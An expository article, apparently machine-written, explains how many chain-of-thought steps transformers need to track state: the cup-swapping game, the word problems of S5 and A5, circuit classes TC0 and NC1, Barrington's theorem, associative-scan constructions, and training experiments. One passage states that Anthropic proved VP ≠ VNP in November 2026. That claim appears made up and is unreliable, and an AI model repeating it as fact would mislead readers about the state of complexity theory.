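# How many chain-of-thought steps a transformer needs to simulate automata and multiply group elements

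## What is being tracked, and what counts as a step?

State tracking is the task of working out the final state of a system after a sequence of updates, such as the position in a chess game after a list of moves or the value of a variable when a program ends. Each update acts on the result of the earlier ones, which makes the task a useful test for transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. A transformer generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and does a fixed number of layers of computation for each token. The tokens it generates between reading a question and answering it are its chain of thought, or chain. Researchers want to know how long the chain has to be for the model to follow a given number of updates.

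### Five cups and four swaps

Five cups stand in a row at positions 1 to 5 and carry the letters A to E. Somebody reads out a list of swaps, and the player has to say which cup ends where. With four swaps the game runs like this:

| Update | Swap the cups at positions | Row afterwards | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | A B C D E | 12345 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E | 32145 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | C B E D A | 52143 |
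| 3 | 2 and 3 | C E B D A | 53142 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | D E B C A | 53412 |

The last column gives the same information as the row of letters in a form that suits calculation. Its first digit is the current position of cup A, its second the position of cup B, and so on, so 53412 means A is at position 5, B at 3, C at 4, D at 1 and E at 2. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) use this notation in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* and read a list of rearrangements from left to right, earliest first.

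The order of the swaps matters in this game. Swapping positions 3 and 5 and then positions 1 and 3 gives E B A D C, whereas the order in the table gives C B E D A after two updates. Counting how often each swap occurs is therefore not enough to find the answer.

### Automata, groups and the word problem

The game is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state once for each symbol it reads. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) defines one by a set of states Q, a set of input symbols Σ, a starting state q₀, a transition function δ that maps a state and a symbol to the next state, and a set of accepting states for yes-or-no questions. After reading the i-th symbol σᵢ, the machine is in state qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, σᵢ). For the cups, the states are the 120 possible rows, the symbols are the ten possible swaps, and δ applies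 the swap to the row.

Tracking only where cup A ends up takes a much smaller automaton, with just five states. In the example, A moves from 1 to 3 to 5 and then stays. This automaton is no easier to simulate in the sense that matters here. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024), finding where a single ball ends up, for every possible list of swaps, is already as hard as the full five-object problem. The difficulty also remains when the automaton reads only two symbols. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) describes a five-state automaton that reads only 0s and 1s. A 0 moves every state one place round a ring of five, while a 1 moves the first four states one place round a ring of four and leaves the fifth where it is. Repeating these two moves in various orders produces all 120 rearrangements of the five states.

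A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the set. One element, the identity, changes nothing; every element has an inverse that undoes it; and (ab)c always equals a(bc). The 120 rearrangements of five objects form the group S5, in which combining a with b means doing a and then b. The word problem of a group is to compute the product g₁g₂…gₙ of a list of its elements. The running product sᵢ = g₁g₂…gᵢ is the state after i updates, and each update combines the previous state with one new element, sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁gᵢ. The cup game is the word problem of S5 with lists that contain only swaps. This restriction loses no generality, because a short series of swaps can produce any rearrangement.

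Some authors state the word problem as a yes-or-no question. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as deciding whether the product equals the identity. For a fixed finite group, this is nearly equivalent to computing the product, because the product is h exactly when appending the inverse of h to the list makes the product the identity. For S5, a machine can find the product by running 120 such tests in parallel, one for each element.

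Many automata are not groups because their updates destroy information. Setting a variable to 4, for example, erases its old value, and no later update can restore it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates using examples from programming: writing a constant once, overwriting a variable with a new value, changing a variable by reference to itself (x = x + 5), and copying or swapping between variables. Swapping is the hardest kind, and it is the same problem as the cup game.

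### What a single forward pass can do

A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention gives each position information from the positions before it, and then a small network transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass.

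A longer input adds positions to each layer but does not add layers. A model with thirty layers has the same thirty whether the list contains four swaps or four thousand. It can follow a short list in one pass, but the number of operations it can perform one after another does not grow with the length of the list.

Generated tokens get around this limit because the model appends each new token to its input and runs again on the longer text. Each token can therefore depend on the one before it, so T generated tokens link T forward passes in sequence. In the cup example, if the first generated token records the row C B A D E, the next pass needs only that row and the second swap.

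Theorists describe precisely what a transformer can compute in one pass by comparing the pass to a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates without loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output, which measures how many operations must happen one after another.

- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, where each gate may read any number of inputs and the gates include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.
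- NC1 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to log n can solve, with gates that read at most two inputs each.

Every TC0 problem is also in NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier shown that a single forward pass is in TC0, assuming log precision, meaning that the bits used for each of the model's numbers are proportional to log n. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any procedure that runs the model a constant number of times, since stacking a constant number of constant-depth circuits gives a circuit of constant depth.

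Constant depth can still be large. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) bounded how many elementary operations can follow one another in one pass of Google's Gemma 3 models. For the one-billion-parameter version, their upper bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, which comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum length. The logarithm appears because they allow each gate only two inputs, so adding T numbers takes log₂T levels. A majority gate reads all its inputs at once, so counting in majority gates hides this growth. Either way, doubling the input hardly deepens the computation. With two-input gates, it adds eight operations to this model's bound of more than four thousand.

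### Solvable groups and Barrington's theorem

Some word problems can easily be solved in constant depth. For example, suppose each instruction in a list either flips a light switch or leaves it alone. The final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and a layer of majority gates can count flips without regard to order. The same method works for Z60, the numbers 0 to 59 under addition modulo 60, where the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 60. Both groups are commutative, meaning that ab always equals ba.

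Constant depth is enough for any solvable group, even if the order of multiplication matters. A solvable group can be built up in layers from commutative groups. Formally, it has a series of subgroups, from the identity alone up to the whole group, in which each subgroup is normal in the next and the quotient of the two is commutative. One example is A4, the group of the twelve permutations of four objects that can be made with an even number of swaps. The identity and the three permutations that swap the objects in two pairs form a commutative subgroup. If permutations that differ only by an element of this subgroup are treated as the same, A4 reduces to a cyclic group of three elements, which is also commutative. A circuit can handle the layers one at a time, and the number of layers depends on the group, not on the length of the list.

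Neither S5 nor A5, the group of the 60 even permutations in S5, has such a series. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is complete for NC1. "Complete" means the problem is in NC1 and a very shallow circuit can translate any other NC1 problem into it.

The easier half, membership in NC1, follows from the rule that (ab)c = a(bc). This lets us multiply neighbours in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, until one element remains after about log₂n levels.

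For the other half, Barrington turned a logical formula into a list of group elements. Suppose a list P multiplies to an element a if statement p is true and to the identity if p is false, and a list Q does the same for a statement q and an element b. The lists P⁻¹ and Q⁻¹ undo P and Q. The combined list P Q P⁻¹ Q⁻¹ then multiplies to aba⁻¹b⁻¹ when both statements are true. When p is false, only Q Q⁻¹ remains, which cancels, and the same happens to P P⁻¹ when q is false. So the combined list computes "p and q", as long as aba⁻¹b⁻¹ is not the identity.

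In S5, aba⁻¹b⁻¹ need not be the identity. For example, let a be the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1 and b the cycle 1→3→5→4→2→1. Then aba⁻¹b⁻¹ is the cycle 1→3→2→5→4→1. Because this is also a cycle through all five positions, the trick can be repeated at each level of the formula. Each level makes the list at most four times as long, so a formula of logarithmic depth gives a list of polynomial length. In a commutative group, aba⁻¹b⁻¹ is always the identity, so the trick fails at the first level. In a solvable group, it fails after a fixed number of levels.

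So if constant-depth threshold circuits could solve the cup game for lists of every length, TC0 would equal NC1. Almost all specialists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, and a proof does not look close. Lecture slides from April 2026 by Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) still list as a big open problem whether TC0 leaves out anything in NEXP, a class vastly larger than NC1. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Any claim that a transformer needs a chain for S5 because the problem lies outside TC0 therefore rests on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1.

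To compare groups that differ only in structure, Merrill and colleagues chose three with exactly 60 elements: Z60, which is commutative; A4 × Z5, which pairs an element of A4 with a number modulo 5 and is solvable but not commutative; and A5, the smallest non-solvable group. Random guessing scores 1 in 60 on all three, and each has the same number of elements for a model to learn. The four swaps of the cup game, taken in pairs, become two even permutations, 52143 and 43215, so the list is also a two-element word in A5.

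### Steps, tokens and serial rounds

"The length of the chain" can mean three different things, and the cup game keeps them apart.

A step is the part of the chain that records one intermediate state. A model that writes the four rows after the start in the table has taken four steps.

Tokens measure how much text those steps take up. If the vocabulary has a separate token for each of the 120 rows, the four steps take four tokens. If it has one token per letter, they take twenty, not counting commas. He and colleagues give each group element a single token in the small models they train, so the two counts are equal, but in ordinary text they differ. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) gives the example of "X1843=0", which is one reasoning step but may need several tokens. A chain can also contain tokens that record no new state. *On the Complexity of Determinations*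 (2026) counts summaries of the context, backtracking and repeated derivations as overhead, separate from the length that the task itself requires.

The number of serial rounds is the length of the longest chain of results in which each needs the one before it. In the table, every row needs the row above it, so four steps take four rounds. Another method multiplies the swaps in pairs. The first two swaps multiply to 52143 and the last two to 43215, and neither calculation needs the other. Multiplying these two results gives 53412, as before, so this method writes three products in two rounds. For 1,024 elements, it would write 1,023 products in ten rounds, while the row-by-row method would take 1,024 rounds. A transformer still generates the 1,023 products one token after another, but most of them do not depend on the token just before.

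The theorems and experiments don't all count the same thing. Circuit depth counts rounds of computation, each of which can include any amount of parallel work. For tasks on which constant-depth circuits must sometimes fail, He and colleagues prove that a chain of thought that makes a model outperform the best such circuit must build on itself over a number of rounds that grows with the input length. Logarithmic growth, such as ten rounds for 1,024 elements, would satisfy this theorem, which leaves open whether the number of written steps could also grow that slowly.

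"Linear" means proportional to n, the number of input symbols. One step per symbol is linear and is enough for any finite automaton. One step per ten symbols is also linear, with a smaller constant. Logarithmic growth is much slower, because doubling the input adds only one step. For a fixed automaton, the number of tokens per state is bounded, so a linear number of steps also means a linear number of tokens.

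Some tests count a smaller quantity than n. In the object-swap task of *SanSi* (2026), five people exchange objects in pairs, and the difficulty k is the number of times one particular object changes hands. In the cup example, n = 4 but k = 2 for cup A, because the third and fourth swaps don't move it. Skipping those swaps would save work, but a player must already know that A is at position 5 to tell that they are safe to skip.

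## How much can a transformer track without writing anything?

A transformer needs to write out a step only if it can't do without it, so counting the steps starts with what a single forward pass can compute. The simplest method applies one update per layer, so that layer 1 computes the state after the first update, layer 2 the state after the second, and so on. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes the limit of this method. Each state depends on the one before, so it has to be computed in a higher layer, and a long enough sequence of updates runs out of layers. A model can handle far more updates with the same number of layers if it doesn't compute the states in order.

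### Multiplying neighbours, then pairs of pairs

In the cup game, multiplying swaps in pairs saved rounds. A transformer can do the same inside its layers with a method called the associative scan. In layer 1, each position multiplies the element just before it by its own. In layer 2, each position takes the product of two elements held two places back and puts it in front of its own, which gives a product of four. In layer 3, it looks four places back. After layer l, each position holds the product of the last 2ˡ elements up to and including its own, or the whole running product if there are fewer than that.

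For eight elements, this table gives the range of elements whose product each position holds:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| After layer 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 1–7 | 1–8 |

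Suppose the eight elements are the four swaps of the cup game, played twice. After layer 1, position 8 holds the product of the last two swaps, 43215. In layer 2 it reads 52143 from position 6 and gets 53412. In layer 3 it reads 53412, the product of the first round, from position 4 and gets 24153, so cup A is at position 2 in the game. All eight running products are ready by the end of layer 3, without the model writing anything. A million elements would take only twenty layers.

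Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can run this scan for any finite automaton, with log₂T layers (rounded up) for T input symbols. For automata that are not groups, the scan combines maps instead of states. Each symbol maps every state to a next state, and composing two such maps gives a third, even when they send several states to the same one. Each layer needs only two attention heads, one to fetch the position's own map and one to fetch the map the right distance back. A small network then composes the two. Each position needs a vector of only 2|Q| + 2 numbers, where |Q| is the number of states. For the five cup positions that is twelve numbers, five for each of two maps such as 53412 and two to mark the place in the list.

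### Counting instead of composing

Some automata need even less depth. Liu and colleagues track the light switch in a single layer. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over the earlier positions computes the share of them that are flips. The share alone does not give the count, so they add a dummy position that takes just enough weight to make the head return the number of flips divided by the same constant at every position in the list. The small network after the attention then only has to store a table of which counts are odd and which are even. The same layer works for addition modulo any number m, with a table that grows in proportion to m times the length of the list.

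Counting also works for solvable groups that are not commutative. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a ring on which a marker can "advance" one place in its current direction or "reverse" that direction. On a ring of three places, the moves generate a group with the same structure as S3, the group of six rearrangements of three objects. The order of the moves matters. Starting at place 0, the sequence advance, reverse, advance, advance, reverse, advance, advance leaves the marker at place 1, but the same moves with all five advances first would leave it at place 2.

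Two rounds of counting are enough for this. The first finds whether the number of reversals so far is odd or even at each position, which gives the direction of travel. The second adds +1 for each forward advance and −1 for each backward one (here +1 −1 −1 +1 +1 = 1) and takes the sum modulo 3. The depth stays the same however long the list is.

For automata with updates that erase information, Liu and colleagues add a memory unit. A single attention head can find the most recent symbol that overwrote the memory and ignore everything before it. Krohn and Rhodes proved that any finite automaton can be broken into permutation parts and memory units, chained so that each part's updates can depend on the states of the earlier parts. If all the permutation parts are solvable, a transformer of constant depth can simulate the whole chain. The cup game does not meet this condition.

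The constants in the general theorem can be enormous. The depth bound grows roughly with the square of the number of states, |Q|, and the bound on the width of the feedforward networks contains |Q|^O(2^|Q|). Some automata need much smaller transformers. Liu and colleagues found a two-layer solution for tracking a walker in a corridor with a wall at each end, where a move into the wall does nothing. The first layer adds up all the moves, and the second finds the last time the walker touched a wall and counts from there.

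### From possible to learned

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training will find them, as Mozer and colleagues note of the results on logarithmic depth.

Liu and colleagues tested this by training small GPT-2-style models on 19 automata. Each input was 100 random symbols, and the target at every position was the correct state. They varied the number of layers from 1 to 16 and kept the best of 20 runs. For every automaton, including A5 and S5, models of some depth exceeded 99% accuracy. The nine-place corridor needed two layers, as in the construction, and some attention heads in the trained models did pick out the moments when the walker was at a wall.

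For the groups, the depth needed in training does not match the predictions from solvability very well. Models trained on A5 passed 99% accuracy with seven layers, the number the scan would need for 100 elements. Models needed ten layers for A4, a solvable subgroup of A5, and thirteen for S4, the solvable group of all rearrangements of four objects, as many as for S5. Liu and colleagues warn that bigger groups come with more informative labels, which may have made A5 easier to learn than A4. These results also come from the best runs, and the median seven-layer A5 model reached only 77%. At a length of 100, a constant-depth method and a logarithmic-depth one can need similar numbers of layers, and Liu and colleagues did not try to distinguish them.

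Counting also has the weakness that a table from counts to answers is reliable only for counts that appeared in training. Liu and colleagues trained models on the light-switch problem with lists of 40 symbols, half of them flips on average. Accuracy fell sharply on lists of the same length with far more or far fewer flips.

### Two mechanisms in language models

Accuracy alone is not enough to identify which method a model uses, so Li and colleagues looked inside the models. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models, some pretrained on ordinary text and some starting from random weights, on a million lists of 100 permutations from S3 or S5. The model had to give the running product after every element. Most of the work used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, whose twelve layers are too few to apply the hundred updates one per layer.

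Before looking, they wrote down what they would expect to see from four methods: one update per layer, a constant-depth method, the scan, and a mixture described below. Two tests did most of the work:

- **Patching.** Change the first permutation in the list, so that the right answer changes. Then, at one layer, copy in the internal vectors that the model produced for the original list, from the start up to some position. If the original answer comes back, those vectors carried the information. In a scan, the influence of the first element spreads over twice as many positions with each layer, so the stretch that has to be restored doubles too.
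- **Probing.** Train a simple linear classifier to read the answer off the vector at the last position, layer by layer. In a scan it should succeed on lists that get exponentially longer with depth.

The trained models fell into two groups. In the first, the results of both tests matched the scan, and attention formed a rough tree, with later layers linking positions that were further apart.

The models in the second group used a shortcut in their early layers to find the product's parity, then used a scan-like process for the rest. A permutation's parity is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to make. The parity of a product depends only on how many of its factors are odd, so a model can find it by counting, as with the light switch. Knowing the parity rules out half the possible answers.

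Several findings support this account of the second group. After about the second layer, the probe for S3 gave the correct answer a probability of one third, as expected if only the parity were available, since three of the six permutations share each parity. Copying in vectors at the middle layers restored part of the right answer but not its parity. Some early attention heads attended almost only to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of list lengths at which it significantly favoured odd permutations. The top heads reached 90% for S3 and 84% for S5, compared with at most 6% in the pure-scan models.

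Models of the second kind first got the parity right over all 100 positions and only then learned the states, while pure-scan models improved on both together. When the lists grew too long, models of the second kind started getting the state wrong before the parity. Pure-scan models could generally handle longer lists.

Which mechanism a model learns depends partly on chance. Sometimes two runs that differed only in the order of their training data learned different mechanisms. GPT-2 models learned the scan and the parity mechanism about equally often. Pythia models tended to learn the scan if they were pretrained and the parity mechanism if they were not. Li and colleagues could also influence which mechanism a model learned. Models first trained to predict parity went on to use it, and models first trained on artificial documents with a topic structure always learned the scan.

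None of the models showed signs of applying one update per layer. More surprisingly, none showed signs of a full constant-depth method for S3, although S3 is solvable and the two rounds of counting described above would suffice. Only the counting part of that method appeared. Li and colleagues note that the expected patterns are necessary for each method but not sufficient, so the real computation may be messier than either description.

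### Where the layers run out

In both sets of experiments the lists had 100 elements, and the best models had enough layers for them. He et al. measured how long a list a model with a fixed number of layers can handle. They trained models with 2, 4 and 8 layers from scratch on lists of random elements of A5, with no chain. Again the target at every position was the correct running product. When they gave only the final answer as the target, the models learned nothing, not even addition modulo 60 on lists of eight numbers.

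Even with the help, accuracy on A5 collapsed at list length n = 16 for two layers and n = 64 for four. Eight layers still reached 0.886 at n = 64. He and colleagues also measured each model's tracked prefix, the longest initial stretch of the list over which its accuracy was at least 0.9 at every position. With two and four layers, the length of this prefix stayed about the same however long the list was.

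| Layers | Accuracy on the final product | Tracked prefix | Prefix a pairwise scan would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | collapses at n = 16 | about 8 | 4 |
| 4 | collapses at n = 64 | about 30 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.886 at n = 64 | about 110 | 256 |

The two shallower models did better than a scan that multiplies two partial products per layer. A layer can combine more than two, because several attention heads can fetch several partial products at once, and the small network can multiply three or four of them if it has room for the larger table. That table grows quickly, from 3,600 entries for pairs of A5 elements to 216,000 for triples.

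It is less clear how the prefix grows with depth. The prefix grew by a factor of about 3.75 from two layers to four, and by about 3.7 from four to eight. Doubling with every layer would give factors of 4 and 16. The prefix may be proportional to the square of the depth, since it roughly quadruples each time the number of layers doubles. The formula 2L², for L layers, gives 8, 32 and 128 for two, four and eight layers. Alternatively, the prefix may double with each layer, and something else may have limited the largest model.

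There are reasons to take the second possibility seriously. He and colleagues compared only lists of up to 128 elements, because at 256 their training budget was too small even for the commutative groups. A prefix of 110 is therefore close to the longest they could have seen. The training of the eight-layer models also looks uneven. A model that can follow 110 elements should have no trouble with 64, yet the average accuracy at 64 was below 0.9. Most settings had only three random seeds, so one bad run would be enough to pull the average that low.

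Three data points are too few to tell whether the prefix length grows with the square of the depth or by doubling, and the two predictions soon differ widely. At 64 layers, the square law gives a prefix of about 8,000 elements, while doubling gives one longer than any text. Liu and colleagues' results on A5 don't settle the question either. Their models' best accuracy, averaged over all 100 positions, was 23% with two layers, 47% with four and 99% with six. That looks like faster growth than the square law, but their lists used only three of A5's 60 elements.

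### A shortcut that training missed

At n = 128, He and colleagues' four-layer models still got everything right on Z60 but only a quarter right on A4 × Z5. Both are solvable groups of 60 elements for which a constant-depth solution exists, so in principle the models should have had no trouble with either at any length.

The elements of A4 fall into the three classes described earlier, and the four members of a class differ only by a double swap. He and colleagues found that their models predicted both the class and the Z5 part with an accuracy of at least 0.999, which narrows the 60 possible answers to four. The models then guessed among those four and were right 25% of the time.

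The missing part needs a second round of counting, like the one on the ring. Multiplying by an element of a different class changes the labels of the double swaps, so the model has to relabel each one according to the running class before counting it. A model that already has the running class at every position has the information to do this.

He and colleagues report only that training did not find the second round. A likely reason is that a model with the relabelling mostly right still does no better than chance on a long list. The relabelled double swaps combine like flips of two light switches, so a single wrong label changes the result. Counting classes, by contrast, does not require the model to learn anything else first.

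Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. On long lists of S5 elements, a four-layer model without a chain can do no better than find the parity of the product and guess among the elements with that parity. With the running products as targets, many runs did learn the parity, including all eight at n = 128. A model trained to predict only the parity of the final product, on lists of 16 to 64 elements, still did no better than chance after 120,000 training steps.

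More layers might have helped with A4 × Z5, since Liu and colleagues' models learned A4 at length 100 once they had ten layers. It is unknown whether those models learned the second round of counting or were simply deep enough to run a scan.

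## How does writing one state per input symbol solve the task?

A model that writes down each state only has to apply one update per forward pass, so a few layers are enough for a list of any length.

### One update per pass

Suppose the model has read the symbols x₁ to xₙ and has written the states up to qᵢ₋₁. The next pass works like this:

1. The last token in the text is qᵢ₋₁, so the vector at the final position already contains the current state.
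2. An attention head at that position fetches the symbol xᵢ from the input.
3. The feedforward network, the small network that follows attention in each layer, looks up the next state δ(qᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) in a table. The model writes this state, qᵢ, as its next token.

In the cup game, with one token per row, the passes run like this:

| Pass | Last token in the text | Swap fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
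| 1 | 12345 | 1 and 3 | 32145 |
| 2 | 32145 | 3 and 5 | 52143 |
| 3 | 52143 | 2 and 3 | 53142 |
| 4 | 53142 | 1 and 4 | 53412 |

Each line is easy to check by hand, because swapping the cups at positions 2 and 3 exchanges the digits 2 and 3 wherever they appear in the running product.

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a simple way to store such a table in a feedforward network. The vector marks the current state with a 1 in one of |Q| places and the current symbol with a 1 in one of |Σ| places, with zeros elsewhere. The network has one hidden unit for each state-symbol pair. Each unit adds the entries for its state and its symbol, subtracts 1.5, replaces a negative result with zero, and doubles what is left. This gives 1 if both match and 0 otherwise, so exactly one unit is active, and its outgoing weights contain the next state.

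The table therefore has |Q| × |Σ| entries. That is 3,600 for A5 and 14,400 for S5, one for each pair of group elements. The cup game needs only 1,200 because its lists contain just the ten swaps, and following cup A alone takes 50. The table's size doesn't depend on the length of the list, so doubling the list doubles the number of passes but doesn't change the network.

The method has no protection against mistakes. In a group, two different states stay different after the same update, so one wrong state makes all the later ones wrong unless a second mistake cancels the first. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026), a language model read a stream of permutations while a separate program multiplied them using the S5 table. In one run the model misread event 278 of 43,687, and the program's state was wrong from there to the end. Automata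 whose updates erase information can recover from mistakes, because overwriting a variable also overwrites any error in it.

### Finding the i-th symbol

Fetching the right symbol is the hardest part of the construction. The model has to fetch x₃ on the third pass and x₄ on the fourth, but the state does not show how many updates produced it. For example, the row 53142 can occur after three swaps or after 301.

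One solution uses the position information that transformers usually add to each token's vector. *Iteration Head* (Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues, 2024) describes a circuit that does this with only two layers. In the first layer, attention finds the marker at the end of the input and copies its position. The feedforward network subtracts this from the current position to get the number of the current step. In the second layer, attention fetches the input symbol with that number, and the feedforward network computes the next state.

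Cabannes and colleagues also found this circuit in two-layer models, with one attention head per layer, that they trained on lists of up to 32 symbols. In a model trained on parity, the light-switch problem, the first head attended to the end marker throughout the chain and the second moved along the input one symbol at a time. This attention pattern hardly changed with the contents of the list. They also trained a model to copy its input, then reached 100% accuracy on parity by retraining only the second feedforward network. This makes sense because attention works the same way for every automaton and only the table differs.

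Learned position vectors like these exist only for positions that occurred in training. Merrill and Sabharwal gave a construction that works without any position information, by counting tokens. It puts a start marker with the value 1 in front of the list and gives all other tokens the value 0. At input symbol xⱼ, a head averages these values over the j tokens before that symbol and returns 1/j. During the chain, another head averages over the start marker and the generated tokens, and returns 1/k on the k-th pass. The model then has to find the input symbol for which j equals k.

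Attention scores each earlier position by an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. It cannot test for equality directly. With the plain fractions, symbol j would score 1/k × 1/j. This is always largest for j = 1, so every pass would fetch the first symbol.

Merrill and Sabharwal's solution is the layer-norm hash, which turns each number into a direction. It uses layer normalisation, an operation that transformers contain anyway to keep training stable. In the simplified form that the proof uses, it subtracts the mean from the entries of a vector and then rescales the vector to length 1. For two numbers x and y, the hash is

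φ(x, y) = layernorm(x, y, −x, −y).

The mirrored entries make the mean zero, so only the rescaling has any effect. The hash of a whole number k is φ(k, 1) = (k, 1, −k, −1)/√(2k² + 2), and the inner product of the hashes of j and k is

φ(j, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (jk + 1)/√((j² + 1)(k² + 1)).

The inner product of two vectors of length 1 is at most 1. Setting the formula equal to 1 and squaring gives (jk + 1)² = (j² + 1)(k² + 1), which simplifies to (j − k)² = 0. So the score is 1 if j equals k and smaller otherwise. Replacing j and k with 1/j and 1/k gives the same score, so the head can use the fractions it already has.

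On the third pass of the cup game, the four swaps have scores of 0.894, 0.990, 1 and 0.997. The attention head retrieves the third swap because its score is the highest.

The rescaling also helps compare counts from different places in the text. A head that counts by spreading its weight evenly returns the count divided by the number of positions, so a count of 3 appears as 3/8 at position 8 and 3/12 at position 12. If the model pairs each value with 1/i, where i is the position, (3/8, 1/8) and (3/12, 1/12) both point in the direction (3, 1) and have the same hash.

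### What the theorem assumes

Merrill and Sabharwal prove in their Theorem 1 that for every finite automaton, a transformer of fixed size can decide whether the automaton accepts an input of n symbols by generating n + 1 tokens, one for each of the n states and one for the verdict. Their proof also generates the starting state, but the end of the input can take its place, as in the iteration head. The theorem does not depend on the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1, whereas the claim that a single pass cannot do the same at log precision does.

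The proof relies on three idealisations:

- **Saturated attention.** Each head divides its weight equally among the positions with the highest score and gives the others none. In real transformers every position gets some weight, and scores of 1 and 0.997 would mix the third swap with the fourth almost equally. Multiplying all the scores by a large number sharpens the difference, but that number has to grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the list length, because the gap between neighbouring symbols shrinks to about 1/(2i⁴) at symbol i.
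- **Projected pre-norm.** The model can apply layer normalisation to a chosen part of a vector. Standard transformers normalise the whole vector, so everything else stored there would affect the scale of the hash.
- **Log precision.** Telling symbol i from its neighbour takes about 4 log₂ i bits, which is some 40 bits for a thousand symbols. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the neighbour's score would round to 1 from about the 65th symbol on.

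A real model would therefore need another way to find its place in a long list, such as the position vectors in the iteration head. Like the shortcut constructions, the theorem does not show whether training produces the right weights, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out.

### One logic gate per step

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for numbers with a constant number of bits, which they argue is closer to practice. Meta's Llama 2 uses a 16-bit format that can represent 256 and 258 but nothing in between, so the model cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens.

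At constant precision, a single pass can solve only problems in AC0, the class for constant-depth circuits without majority gates. Circuits in this class cannot decide whether a list of bits contains an even number of 1s. The S5 word problem includes that question as a special case, since each 1 can stand for the same swap and each 0 for the identity. The need for a chain at constant precision is therefore proved without assuming TC0 ≠ NC1.

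Their main construction simulates any circuit of T gates with a chain of T tokens, one for each gate's output. The gates are ordered so that each comes after its inputs. Each position vector stores the type of the next gate and the indices of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, the feedforward network applies the gate, and the model writes the resulting bit. For example, suppose gate 3 is NOT of input 1, and gate 4 is AND of input 2 and gate 3. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the chain is 1, 1.

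For a finite automaton, a circuit of fixed size can carry out one update, and n copies of it in a row process the whole list. The chain is still linear in n, but each update takes as many tokens as the circuit has gates, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's chain uses one token per update. The circuit is also part of the position vectors, so every input length needs its own network, and the vectors have to grow with log n to keep the positions distinct. But the method works for every problem that polynomial-size circuits can solve, not only for automata.

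Li, Liu and colleagues tested the theory by training small GPT-style models from scratch on four tasks, one of them composing permutations of five objects. Each permutation took seven tokens, for five digits and two brackets, and the chain listed the running products. They compared three kinds of training:

- with only the final product as the target;
- with the running products as extra targets at the input positions, but without the model reading them back;
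- with the running products as a chain that the model reads as it goes.

The middle condition is important because a chain also gives the model many more correct answers to learn from. Only the models with a chain solved the task well, even though Li, Liu and colleagues counted a chain as correct only if every token was right. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five digits. On the tasks that are hard to do in parallel, the chain helped most when the model had few layers.

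This fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the theorem is about lists of every length, and a model that fails at one length may have too few layers or too little training. For example, Liu and colleagues' models solved S5 at length 100 without a chain of thought once they had thirteen layers.

### What a step costs in tokens

Writing each state as a single token uses the fewest tokens, but it becomes impractical as the number of objects grows, because m objects have m! arrangements. With ten objects, the vocabulary would need 3,628,800 tokens.

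The model can instead write the arrangement with one token per object, which makes each token easier to compute. The swap of positions 3 and 5, written as a permutation, is 12543. To update 32145, the model replaces each digit with the entry at that place in 12543. The first digit is 3, and the third entry is 5, so the new state begins with 5. Doing the same for the other digits gives 52143. Each new token needs two fetches, one for the old digit and one for the entry it points to, and the model no longer needs the table with 14,400 entries.

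Rewriting the whole state after each of n updates to m objects takes about m × n tokens. A thousand swaps take about 5,000 tokens with five cups and 52,000 with a pack of 52 cards. The total grows linearly with n if m is fixed and quadratically if m grows in proportion to n. It grows slightly faster than quadratically once there are so many objects that their names take several tokens.

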